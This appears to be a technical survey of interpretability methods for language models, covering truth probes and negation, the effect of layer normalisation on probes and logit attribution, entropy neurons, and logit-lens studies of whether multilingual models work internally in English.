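Adding "not" flips both t and p, so the reading along P stays the same within each pair. Training a probe only on affirmative statements uses just the first and third rows, where G and P agree, so the training data don't show which of them tracks truth. If P is the stronger signal, the probe will mostly follow P and classify "Nairobi is not in Kenya" as true and "Nairobi is not in Peru" as false.

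In this example, P is whether Nairobi and the country belong together. Marks and Tegmark suggested a feature like this, which they called "close association". Poulis and colleagues say the early probes capture "sentence polarity", which is a little misleading. A direction that recorded only whether "not" was present would give the same reading for every F0 statement, so it couldn't separate the true ones from the false ones. By layer 4, Llama seems to have connected the city with its country, but the "not" has not yet changed the result.

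Poulis and colleagues then measured the fraction of the truth-related variance in the activations that each direction explains. At layer 7, the fraction is about 0.38 for P and about 0.1 for G. At layer 12, it is about 0.33 for each. By layer 16, G explains more than P, and P's share is falling.

These shares let us estimate what a probe trained on plain facts should do with negations. Suppose that G and P are perpendicular and that each share is proportional to the squared length of its direction. The difference between the average true and average false affirmative statement points along G + P, and the same difference for negated statements points along G − P. A probe that uses the first direction will separate the two kinds by:

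```
affirmative:  share of G + share of P
negated:      share of G - share of P
```

| | Affirmative | Negated | Cosine between G + P and G − P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 (G 0.1, P 0.38) | 0.48 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Layer 12 (G 0.33, P 0.33) | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| A later layer (invented: G 0.4, P 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The estimate is rough, but it reproduces the pattern in the probes, which label negated statements backwards in early layers and correctly in later ones. It predicts that in between, at about layer 12, a probe trained on plain facts will do no better than chance on negations.

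### Two dimensions as a stage of processing

Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional result reflects a stage in the model's processing. Bürger and colleagues happened to read LLaMA3-8B at about the depth where the two directions are equally strong. They would have found the polarity-dependent direction dominant at layer 7 and a single general direction dominant a few layers after layer 12.

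*The Geometry of Truth* had already shown the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B in a 2023 appendix. In early layers, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions become perpendicular in later layers and finally align. The plot that made the mismatch famous comes from layer 12, where they are roughly perpendicular. At layer 15, a probe that Marks and Tegmark trained only on the statements without negation labelled 75% of the negated ones correctly, as we would expect if the directions had started to align. Marks and Tegmark guessed that the model first computes something like close association, then a more abstract concept that covers both kinds of statement.

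The evidence for a transition comes from two models and two research groups. Poulis and colleagues' shares for the two directions come from Llama 3.1 8B, and the transition could occur at other depths in other models. Calling the plane a stage is compatible with Bürger and colleagues' claim that it is universal, if "universal" means that many models pass through it.

The same paper makes the stronger claim that the early layers have not yet computed the truth direction. But G explains about a tenth of the truth-related variance at layer 7, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements may be missing a weak general signal that is already there. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues more broadly that earlier work was wrong to treat failed transfer, or probes that point in different directions, as evidence against a general truth direction. At layer 12, for example, the estimate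 above predicts chance performance on negations even though G is as strong as P.

Changing the training data can help as much as changing the layer. If the training set contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the average difference between true and false statements is G, the midpoint of G + P and G − P. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated cities to the training data improved transfer, mainly to other negated statements. Bürger and colleagues also train their lie detector on both kinds, and it labels simple statements with 94% accuracy. They acknowledge that G could still be a combination of other features, in which case it might fail on new kinds of text.

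### Why the usual ways of choosing a layer missed this

Poulis and colleagues note that earlier studies often chose the layer with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance, where true and false statements are farthest apart relative to the spread within each group. If all the statements are affirmative, this ratio can't distinguish G from P, because both separate true statements from false ones. Poulis and colleagues also found that the ratio peaked at different layers for different tasks.

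Choosing the layer on separate data prevents an inflated score, but if those data are also plain facts, layers 5 and 20 would still both look excellent. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests how well truth probes work when the wording of statements is altered. For each model and probe, it picks the best of six layers on the original statements and then uses that layer for the altered ones. This is a fair test of an existing detector, but a drop in accuracy at that layer doesn't show that the probe would be equally fragile at the other five. The data used to find a layer where truth is separate from association must include cases where the two disagree, such as negations.

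### What the choice of layer does not explain

Some tasks stay difficult at every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists peak at much later layers than probes for simple facts, and their peak scores are lower. A probe trained and tested on F4 reached an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on F3 scored only 0.57 on F4. The model can judge an F3 statement without counting, even though the statement is worded as a count. If it says that exactly two of two cities are in France, the model can just check both. Scores drop as soon as the list has three cities.

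Poulis and colleagues say that the model's ability can't explain the failed transfer to F4, because truth is decodable there. But they did not record the model's own answers, and we might also see 0.82 if the model often miscounts. The harder statements are also longer. The result shows that a direction learned on easy statements transfers poorly to counting, but it doesn't show whether the model knows the right answers and represents them differently.

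Transfer was better from simple arithmetic to simple facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on single-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on F0 to F2. This score is hard to explain if the probe had learned only which cities and countries go together.

Instructions also changed the direction. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the new probe directions for F0 to F2 were nearly perpendicular to the old ones. They attribute this to asking the model to judge correctness, but their control experiments suggest that the word "Answer" also contributed. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made little difference, but when they removed "Answer" and kept the question, the direction was again close to the original. Putting random words before the statement and "Answer:" after it also shifted the direction, though by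 less.

The question therefore has little effect on the direction until the prompt also includes a cue to reply. Token position may partly explain this. At the end of a bare statement, the model may be summarising what it has read, whereas after "Answer:" it is about to output yes or no. Zhao and colleagues' two sites for harmfulness and refusal differed in much the same way.

Results also vary between models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (*Probing the Geometry of Truth*, 2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics in eight Llama models and tested them on the negations. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the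 probes, and that weaker models don't represent truth consistently.

This comparison partly depends on the choice of layer. Bao and colleagues read one layer per model, about a third to two-fifths of the way through. For Llama 3.1 8B, they give layer 12 as the best. G and P are about equally strong there, so small differences between topics could decide whether a score falls above or below 0.5. Llama 2 7B might have a consistent truth direction at a later layer, and repeating the test at every layer would show whether it does.

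Still, the choice of layer alone doesn't explain the first failures well. Azaria and Mitchell's method probes the second half of the network, where Llama 3.1 8B handles negations well. If the older models had formed a general truth direction at the same relative depth, their probes should have worked on negated statements. Either those models form one in later layers, or they never form one, or the nonlinear probes learned something else.

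A newer problem is that a model can play a character who believes false things. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist. It tested eight published probes and found that many could not reliably flag the falsehoods, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. A probe that separates truth from negation may still fail to distinguish what is true from what a character would believe.

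### Could the probes be reading the wording?

If early probes can follow association, perhaps the later ones follow some other shortcut in the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked Marks and Tegmark's results against a wording-only floor. To get this floor, Garg trained classifiers on short sequences of words and letters from the same statements, without using a language model. Any accuracy they reach comes from the wording alone. The table compares the floor with the accuracy of the published mass-mean probes:

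| Trained on → tested on | Wording only | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" → Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities → negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities → negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" → "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the probes transfer far better than wording alone could explain. Within each set of number comparisons, however, wording alone reached 0.97 to 0.99, because phrases like "ninety-eight is larger" nearly always appear in true statements. A probe's score of 0.99 there is therefore almost no evidence that it detects truth, and the probe is interesting only because it also succeeds on translations.

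The last two rows are much weaker. Each uses training statements of only one kind, so P or a similar shortcut can dominate. Wording that signals truth in "larger than" statements signals falsehood in "smaller than" statements, so a classifier that relied on it would get everything wrong. The 13B probe gets nearly everything wrong. The larger model also does worse than the smaller one on negated cities. This is evidence against the idea that bigger models always have a more general truth direction, at least at the layers where Marks and Tegmark read them.

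Marks and Tegmark themselves checked whether probes could be tracking probability instead of truth, since true sentences tend to be more probable. They trained probes on text with likely or unlikely endings and no factual claims. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements are less probable than false ones, so probability can't explain the transfer either.

### One component and one token

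The layer-by-layer results come only from the residual stream at the last token. Poulis and colleagues did not test attention heads or MLP outputs, so their curves can't show which blocks strengthen G and weaken P between layers 7 and 16. Truth probes on attention heads have given mixed results compared with probes on the residual stream.

The choice of token also affects the results. When Marks and Tegmark read activations at the last word of a statement instead of the full stop after it, the activations sometimes grouped by that word, so that statements ending in "China" appeared together whether they were true or false. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) finds that truth probes generalize well between short conversations that end with a lie but poorly to longer ones where the lie comes earlier. Adding the same phrase to the end of every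 conversation improved generalization considerably. A low probe score at the last token of a long conversation may therefore mean only that the model's judgement of an earlier statement was not present at that token in a form the probe could read.

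## Reading before or after normalisation

Probes on the residual stream usually read h(l) itself, while the blocks and the unembedding of a model like Llama read only normalised copies of the stream. A probe can therefore detect information that the next block can't read.

Two kinds of normalisation are common. For a vector x with d coordinates:

```
LayerNorm(x) = γ × (x - μ) / σ + β      μ = mean of the x_i

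σ = √( mean of (x_i - μ)² + ε )

RMSNorm(x)   = γ × x / rms(x)           rms(x) = √( mean of x_i² + ε )
```

The learned vectors γ and β scale and shift each coordinate separately, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, while Llama models use RMSNorm.

*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes how LayerNorm, before applying γ and β, removes the part of x that points along (1, 1, ..., 1) and rescales the rest to a length of √d. RMSNorm only rescales x to that length. In Llama 3.1 8B, where d is 4,096, every vector therefore has a length of 64 before it is multiplied by γ.

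Gupta and colleagues also ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models. On average the states had almost no component along (1, 1, ..., 1), so subtracting the mean changes little. The division matters more, because the stream's norm grows with depth, including in Llama 3 8B, and varies a lot between tokens. Normalisation reduces that variation by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the model.

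### What the division removes

Suppose a model's state is (3, 4, 0) after a false statement and (6, 8, 0) after a true one. A linear probe on the raw stream can separate them by checking whether the second coordinate is above 6. After RMSNorm (with every factor in γ equal to 1), both states become (1.04, 1.39, 0), so neither the next block nor a probe of any kind can tell them apart. As Gupta and colleagues point out, γ and β can't restore the lost length, because they are the same for every token.

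The length can still affect the model later. If the next block adds (0, 0, 5) to both states, the sums point in different directions. After the following norm, the third coordinate is 1.22 for the false statement and 0.77 for the true one, so a later block can distinguish them. If a probe succeeds only on the raw stream, then, the next block can't read the property directly, but the property may still influence the model later.

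### A neuron that no token score reads

Normalisation also affects how much credit a component gets for the model's prediction. Suppose the last residual state is (3, 4, 0) and the model chooses between two tokens, whose scores are the first two coordinates after normalisation. One neuron can add 12 to the third coordinate, which is neither token's score.

| | State | Divisor | After RMSNorm | Probability of second token |
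|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron off | (3, 4, 0) | 2.89 | (1.04, 1.39, 0) | 0.586 |
| Neuron on | (3, 4, 12) | 7.51 | (0.40, 0.53, 1.60) | 0.533 |
| Neuron on, divisor held fixed | (3, 4, 12) | 2.89 | (1.04, 1.39, 4.16) | 0.586 |

The neuron makes the vector longer, so normalisation shrinks the two coordinates that matter. The second token is still the most likely, but its probability is lower. The last row shows that a researcher who held the divisor fixed would calculate no effect from the neuron.

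Researchers often hold the divisor fixed because this makes the last step linear. Each token's score is then a sum of contributions, one from each component, and measuring these contributions is called direct logit attribution. RelP, which Arora and colleagues used to find agreement circuits, also holds the divisor fixed, so it could miss a neuron like this one. However, their tests on the original model would reveal the omission if the neuron mattered much.

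### Entropy neurons

Real models contain such neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found a small set, which they called entropy neurons, that use the final norm to change how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens (the entropy of its predictions). Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) then worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

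Entropy neurons are in the last MLP. Their columns in W_out are unusually long, yet the neurons barely change any token's score relative to the others. Stolfo and colleagues found that about a dozen directions in GPT-2 Small have almost no effect on the scores, even though the unembedding maps only 768 coordinates to 50,257 scores. They also found that the entropy neurons write almost entirely along those directions, which correspond to the third coordinate in the example.

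To measure how much of a neuron's influence passes through the norm, the researchers mean-ablated the neuron and recorded the change in the model's loss (its prediction error). They did this once with the divisor free to change and once with it fixed:

```
total effect  = average of | loss[h] - loss[h′] |
direct effect = average of | loss[h] - loss[h′, normalised with the σ of h] |
```

Here h is the last residual state and h′ is the same state with the neuron set to its average. Over 25,600 tokens, the total and direct effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was substantially larger than the direct effect, and for some of them the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Stolfo and colleagues had picked these six partly because they barely affect the scores, so the small direct effect was expected, and the new finding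 is the larger total effect.

Stolfo and colleagues found similar entropy neurons in LLaMA2 7B and in models from the Pythia, Phi and Gemma families. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating these neurons changed the entropy but rarely changed the most likely token. When a text repeats itself, entropy neurons make the model less confident that the repetition will continue, which they interpret as a hedge against confident mistakes. Someone who looked only at these neurons' contributions to token scores would have dismissed them as unimportant.

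### Models without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through the norm, they should stop working without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this by replacing σ with its average over many tokens, a constant that makes the norm linear. Replacing every norm at once ruins the model, so they replaced one at a time and fine-tuned in between. The final GPT-2 XL had a loss only 0.025 higher than the original's on a filtered set of test texts.

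Baroni and colleagues ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium one at a time. This raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. Part of the change came from fine-tuning, because the neurons also became much weaker in a control model that kept its norms through the same amount of training. The version without LayerNorm was also more confident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original. This is consistent with losing the entropy neurons, but Baroni and colleagues suspect other causes too.

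They also measured the error in direct logit attribution. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they subtracted the head's output from the last residual state, recomputed the norm, and recorded how much the correct token's score changed. Direct logit attribution's estimates were off by an average of 49% of the change's typical size, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. Without LayerNorm, the error was zero.

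The 49% figure may exaggerate the problem for studies that use logit differences. A new divisor rescales all the scores together, and much of that change cancels when we subtract one token's score from another's. In the example above, the neuron lowers the second token's score by 0.85 but its lead over the first by only 0.21.

The two papers also use "direct effect" in opposite ways. Stolfo and colleagues hold the divisor fixed when they measure it. Baroni and colleagues recompute the divisor, and call the effect direct because the head's output skips all the later blocks. A paper that reports a direct effect should therefore state whether the divisor was held fixed or recomputed.

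Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the result of activation patching, was no more accurate in the models without LayerNorm, so fixed divisors don't explain every error in attribution.

### Cases where the choice hardly mattered

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. An ideal observer who knew the process would assign a probability to each hidden state after every token. When plotted, these probabilities form a fractal pattern. A linear regression from the last residual state recovered the pattern with a mean squared error of 0.0004 before the final norm and 0.0003 after it.

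The choice of layer mattered more. For a second process, the last residual state did not contain the pattern, and Shai and colleagues recovered it only by joining the states from all layers.

More recently, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) compared the raw and normalised streams using ordinary English in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*. They trained probes to recover the grammatical tree of a sentence, in which links connect words such as a verb and its object. The probe learns a linear map that places words closer together if fewer links separate them. In GPT-2, the best probe on the raw stream recovered 77.55% of the links, and the best probe on the normalised stream recovered 77.41%. The difference is about 47 links out of 33,686, which could easily be noise because they trained only one probe per site.

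They also explain why the scores should be close. A linear probe can imitate most of LayerNorm by itself, because subtracting the mean, multiplying by γ and adding β are the same operations for every token. Only the division by σ differs between tokens:

```
w · LayerNorm(x) + b = (w × γ) · (x - μ) / σ + (w · β + b)
```

If σ were the same for every token, any linear probe on the normalised stream would have an exact equivalent on the raw stream. How much the choice matters therefore depends on how much σ varies across tokens in the dataset.

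The gap between the two kinds of probe was larger than 0.015 only at the deepest sites, where the raw stream's vectors are much longer. The lengths of the token vectors may matter more there, but the gap could also arise because Vigneaux and colleagues used the same starting learning rate at every site. A fixed penalty on large weights causes a similar problem. If the states are ten times longer, a probe needs weights only a tenth as large to give the same scores, so a penalty on squared weights is a hundred times weaker. Probe accuracy on raw states can therefore rise or fall with depth because the penalty's effective strength changes.

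BERT normalises the residual stream itself after each addition, so this choice doesn't arise in the same way. Comparing its already normalised states with raw states from GPT-2 mixes a difference in measurement site with a difference between models.

### A few very large coordinates

Some residual states contain coordinates thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a largest value of 2,622 and a median of 0.2 in one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B. These large values occur in two fixed coordinates, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. They persist through most of the layers and shrink in the last few.

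These values carry almost no information about the text. Replacing them with their averages left the model's performance nearly unchanged, but setting four of them to zero destroyed it. The model therefore depends on them as a kind of constant.

They can make unrelated states look nearly identical. Cosine similarity, a common measure, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Suppose two states share a coordinate of 2,622, while their other 4,095 coordinates are unrelated and have a typical size of 0.3:

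```
cosine ≈ 2622² / (2622² + 4095 × 0.3²) = 0.99995
```

Without the shared coordinate, the cosine would be about 0. Dividing each vector by its length doesn't change the cosine, since it leaves the direction unchanged. Multiplying by γ can lower the cosine if γ is small at that coordinate. The next block would then receive two quite different vectors, although they looked identical in the raw stream.

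Large coordinates distort estimates of dimension too. *Model Internal Sleuthing* counts how many principal components are needed to explain most of the variance in residual states at the target words. The number drops sharply in the middle layers of Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia, where a few components explain even 95% of the variance, but declines gradually in Llama and Gemma. The largest coordinates reach about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stay around 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

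A few words could cause such a collapse. Suppose one coordinate is 8,000 for 1% of the words and 0 for the rest, and 1,500 other coordinates each have a variance of 1:

```
variance of the large coordinate = 0.01 × 0.99 × 8000² ≈ 634,000
share of the total               = 634,000 / (634,000 + 1,500) ≈ 99.8%
```

A single component then explains nearly all the variance, even though the other coordinates vary as much as before. So this collapse to one component doesn't show that the model has squeezed its information into fewer dimensions. Probes for inflection, such as whether a noun is plural, remained accurate in these layers.

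The contrast between Qwen and Llama may partly come from token position. Llama's tokenizer normally puts a special token before the text and Qwen's doesn't, so the first word of a sentence is at the first token only in Qwen. Sun and colleagues found very large values at the first token in every kind of model they describe. A dataset of target words could therefore include these values for Qwen but not for Llama. Repeating the measurement without the first word of each sentence would test this.

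A researcher who compares states by distance or variance should generally exclude starting tokens and delimiters, or rescale each coordinate by its standard deviation over the dataset. Reporting the result with and without the largest coordinates also helps.

Some estimates of intrinsic dimension are unreliable for a different reason. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface on which the states lie, and researchers often estimate it from distances between neighbouring states. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that the true value can't increase from one layer to the next in most standard networks. Yet the usual estimates rise in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. A rise and fall in these estimates across layers is therefore poor evidence that a model first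 expands its representation and then compresses it.

### A false jump at the last layer

Software can mix raw and normalised states without making it obvious. Many researchers get activations from Hugging Face's Transformers library, which can return a list called `hidden_states` with one entry for the embedding and one for the output of each layer. The library's documentation page, *Model outputs*, warns that the last entry may not match a separate output called `last_hidden_state`, because some models normalise the last state before returning it. The page doesn't specify which models do this or whether the normalised version also ends up in the list.

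If the last entry in the list is normalised, all the entries before it are still raw. Suppose the raw stream in Llama has a length of 100 after layer 30, 110 after layer 31 and 120 after layer 32. With every factor in γ equal to 1, the last entry would have a length of 64. A plot of length against depth would show a sudden drop at the last layer, although the stream actually got longer. With realistic values of γ, the vector would also change direction, so it would be less similar to the previous layer's vector. Someone could easily but mistakenly conclude that the last layer reorganises the model's representation.

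The same mistake could affect a dimension curve. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports that the number of components rises again in the last layers of the models where it had collapsed. A normalised last entry could explain a jump at the final point, but not a rise that starts earlier. In Sun and colleagues' results, the large values also start shrinking before the last layer, so the final norm can't fully explain this.

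A researcher can check whether the last entry has already been through the final norm by multiplying it by the unembedding and comparing the result with the model's own scores. If the model does nothing else to its scores, a match means the entry has been normalised. To get the raw state, the researcher can put a hook on the output of the last layer. The check also keeps the researcher from normalising the last entry twice when using the logit lens.

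Clearer names would avoid the problem. For example, Modular's software for running models labels hidden states `ALL` and states after the final norm `ALL_NORMALIZED`.

### What to record and when to test both

"After normalisation" is an incomplete description because each norm has its own γ. The pre-attention norm in layer 21 and the final norm turn the same h(20) into different vectors. Researchers should name the norm and say whether the vector includes γ. Stolfo and colleagues, for example, folded γ into the matrix that follows the norm, which removes it from the normalised vector. Researchers reporting an attribution result should also say whether they recomputed the divisor.

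Testing both sites takes little extra work, since a researcher who has saved the raw states can normalise them afterwards. Testing both is most worthwhile in the last layers and for claims about what the next block can read. A researcher can start by training a probe on only the length of each raw state. If that probe scores well above chance, length predicts the property, and a probe on the raw stream may be relying on it.

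If both probes succeed, the property is decodable from both the residual stream and the next block's input. If only the raw probe succeeds, even when the two probes are tuned separately, researchers should claim only that the property is decodable from the raw stream, and note that the signal seems to depend on the length of the vector.

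## Reading intermediate layers through the output vocabulary

A probe needs labelled examples and tests for only one property. The logit lens avoids training by applying the model's own final norm and unembedding to intermediate layers. Much of its appeal is that it produces a ranking of tokens, which is easy to read. But the model learns to use that norm and unembedding only on the final layer's output, so the ranking may misrepresent what an earlier layer encodes.

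### The logit lens and its bias

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. With U for the unembedding and norm for the final norm, it differs from the full model in one term:

```
model:       scores = U × norm( h(l) + everything later layers add )
logit lens:  scores = U × norm( h(l) )
```

The logit lens reads an intermediate state as if all later layers added zero to it. This would be harmless if those layers only sharpened an existing prediction, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that later layers may add something far from zero on average, which the model can come to rely on as a constant. They also found that the way states vary drifts with depth, partly because a few very large coordinates appear only in some layers.

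One measure of a lens's bias averages each token's probability over a large body of text, once for the lens and once for the model's final output, and computes the divergence between the two averages. A lens can be wrong about individual words and still have low bias, as long as it gives each token about the same average probability as the model does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits for most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

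The lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but less well on GPT-Neo. It has a different problem in BLOOM and OPT 125M, where its top token was often the token the model had just read, in more than half the layers. Anyone interpreting these readings as predictions would be mistaking the model's input for its provisional output.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned matrix A and vector b for each layer:

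```
tuned lens:  scores = U × norm( A(l) × h(l) + b(l) )
```

Training adjusts the tuned lens's matrix A and vector b so that its probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. In Llama 3.1 8B, A would have about 16.8 million entries per layer. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens, and its predictions were closer to the final ones in every model tested.

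But a map with that much freedom can also learn to do some of the later layers' work. Suppose a model is translating the French "fleur" into Chinese, and its state at some layer has three coordinates. The first two are the scores of "flower" and "花", and the third is 3 if the answer should be in Chinese and 0 if it should be in English. Ignoring normalisation, the state (2, 1, 3) gives:

```
logit lens:  flower 2,  花 1            -> 73% flower
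tuned lens:  flower 2,  花 1 + 3 = 4    -> 88% 花
```

The logit lens ignores the third coordinate because neither token's score depends on it. A high third coordinate usually precedes a Chinese answer, so the tuned lens has learned to add that coordinate to the score of "花". The model itself does this only in a later layer. The logit lens therefore misses information that isn't yet in output form, while the tuned lens shows the result of a step the model hasn't yet performed.

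Belrose and colleagues checked whether the tuned lens relies on information the model uses. They removed the directions that most influence the lens from the model's states, and found that these directions tended to have a large effect on the model's output too. This is reassuring, but the check wouldn't catch the problem in the example, where the third coordinate affects both the lens and the output.

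### Do multilingual models think in English?

The best-known use of the logit lens is to study which language a model works in internally. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2 models, whose training text was 89.7% English. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word for the model to translate. They chose single-token Chinese answers with single-token English equivalents, so they could compare the probabilities of the two words directly.

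At the last token of the prompt, neither word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the English word was more probable from layer 41 to layer 70 of 80.

Wendler and colleagues preferred to interpret Llama-2's middle layers as working in a "concept space" that leans towards English, though the results could also suggest that the model translates into English and then into Chinese. On this view, the state represents the idea of a flower, and "flower" ranks first because the English word is the nearest of all the words for that idea.

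Wendler and colleagues supported this with a measure called token energy, which is how closely a state aligns with the tokens' output vectors, relative to how closely those vectors align with one another. It stayed at about 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as Chinese overtook English. So while English ranked highest, most of the state pointed in directions that barely affect any token's score. Those directions could hold the concept, the context and the target language, but the lens can't show what they hold. The low token energy is therefore consistent with a concept space but doesn't demonstrate one. They rejected the tuned lens for this study because training it to match the final Chinese answer would "optimize away" the English signal they wanted to examine.

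### Models with other training languages

If intermediate layers decode to English because of the training data, changing the data should change the result. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three 13-billion-parameter models on tasks with Japanese answers. Llama-2's middle layers decoded to English. Swallow, a Llama-2 model further trained on mostly Japanese text, showed both languages in its middle layers. LLM-jp, whose training text was half English and half Japanese, showed mainly Japanese, with almost no English when the task was to repeat a Japanese word or fill in a missing one in a sentence.

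When LLM-jp answered in languages it had barely seen in training, Japanese was more probable than English in the intermediate layers if the answer was in Chinese, and less probable if it was in French. This counts against English having a special role in every model. It doesn't distinguish between the two explanations of the Llama-2 results, because a model could either translate through its main training language or have concepts that are biased towards that language.

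Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied longer text in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* and concluded in favor of English. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. For Mandarin, the share of words whose English equivalent appeared ranged from 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma-2-27B, which was trained mainly on English. English equivalents usually appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Aya and Llama 3.1 70B they seldom appeared for words like "the" and "and".

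Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards a topic, such as animals, with vectors computed from sentences in different languages. English vectors generally worked best, even when the output was in another language. They argue that in a universal concept space every language's vector should work about equally well. But a shared concept space could also produce this result, because the models know English best and English sentences may give a less noisy estimate of a direction that all the languages share. The steering result does show that the English vector affects the output in other languages, which the lens alone can't show.

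Vocabulary readings also depend on whether tokens can be assigned to languages. "Water" is a word in both English and Dutch, so Schut and colleagues reported such words separately. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that Qwen-3 shifts towards English at earlier layers than two models adapted to Japanese, but it could only compare English with non-English tokens because Japanese and Chinese share so many characters. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tracked the rank of the correct answer to maths problems and found similar curves in every language. Because the answers are numbers, the curves show when the answer becomes readable but very little about the language of the reasoning.

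### Patching concepts between languages

Activation patching doesn't require the state to resemble any token. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran Llama-2 7B on two prompts. One asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the other asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the residual state at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time:

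| Layers where they patched | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

From layer 12, the state carries the instruction to answer in Italian, and a few layers later it also carries the concept. In the same model, Wendler and colleagues' lens favoured English words from about the middle layer. Together, these results suggest that when the lens shows an English word, the state already specifies a different output language, as the third coordinate does in the worked example.

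Dumas and colleagues then asked whether the concept has a separate form for each pair of languages. They averaged the states at the last token of the word being translated across prompts with five different language pairs. They then patched the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt at the corresponding word, from a chosen layer onward. If each pair had its own form, the average should not represent the concept clearly. Instead, the model gave the right Chinese word with higher probability than when they patched from a single prompt. Averaging over several prompts with the same language pair did not produce this gain. Averaging across language pairs also helped in five other models, including Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B.

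This is good evidence for a representation shared across languages, but the shared form could still be English. If the model turned each of the five source words into "book", the average would also represent "book", and the patch would work just as well. A sharper test would use distinctions that English lacks. French *savoir* and *connaître* correspond to German *wissen* and *kennen*, but English has "know" for both. If the patched state held only the English word, the model would have no basis for choosing the right German verb. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only very simple concepts and none that are specific to one language.

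### Recent comparisons of the methods

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and a geometric probe to the same hidden states. The probe models the cluster of states that each language's text produces at a layer and estimates which cluster a new state belongs to. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave the most weight to English, while the tuned lens and the geometric probe favoured the language of the question. The gap was especially large in Llama 3.1, between half and three-quarters of the way through the network.

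Bayazit and colleagues suspect that the tuned lens may partly replace evidence about the intermediate language with evidence about the final one, as Wendler and colleagues had feared. The geometric probe has a different bias because it learns from states the model produces while reading text in each language. It may therefore register the language the model is reading even if later computation doesn't depend on it. Bayazit and colleagues say they can't determine which method, if any, best reflects the model's computation.

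The logit lens and patching agree in at least one case. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) ran both on the same prompts and summed the lens's probabilities over whole scripts instead of single words. When the target was Norwegian Nynorsk, the Latin script's share stayed near 0.50 through layer 15, then climbed to 0.94 by layer 19. The probability of common English words such as "the" peaked at 0.47 in layer 22 and was close to zero by layer 33. When the target was Russian, Cyrillic stayed at 0.10 or below through layer 23, then rose to 0.38 at layer 24. Patching gave mostly the same onsets, layer 16 for Latin script and English and layer 24 for the others. The paper concludes that the model first defaults to English and Latin script, and commits to a particular target later.

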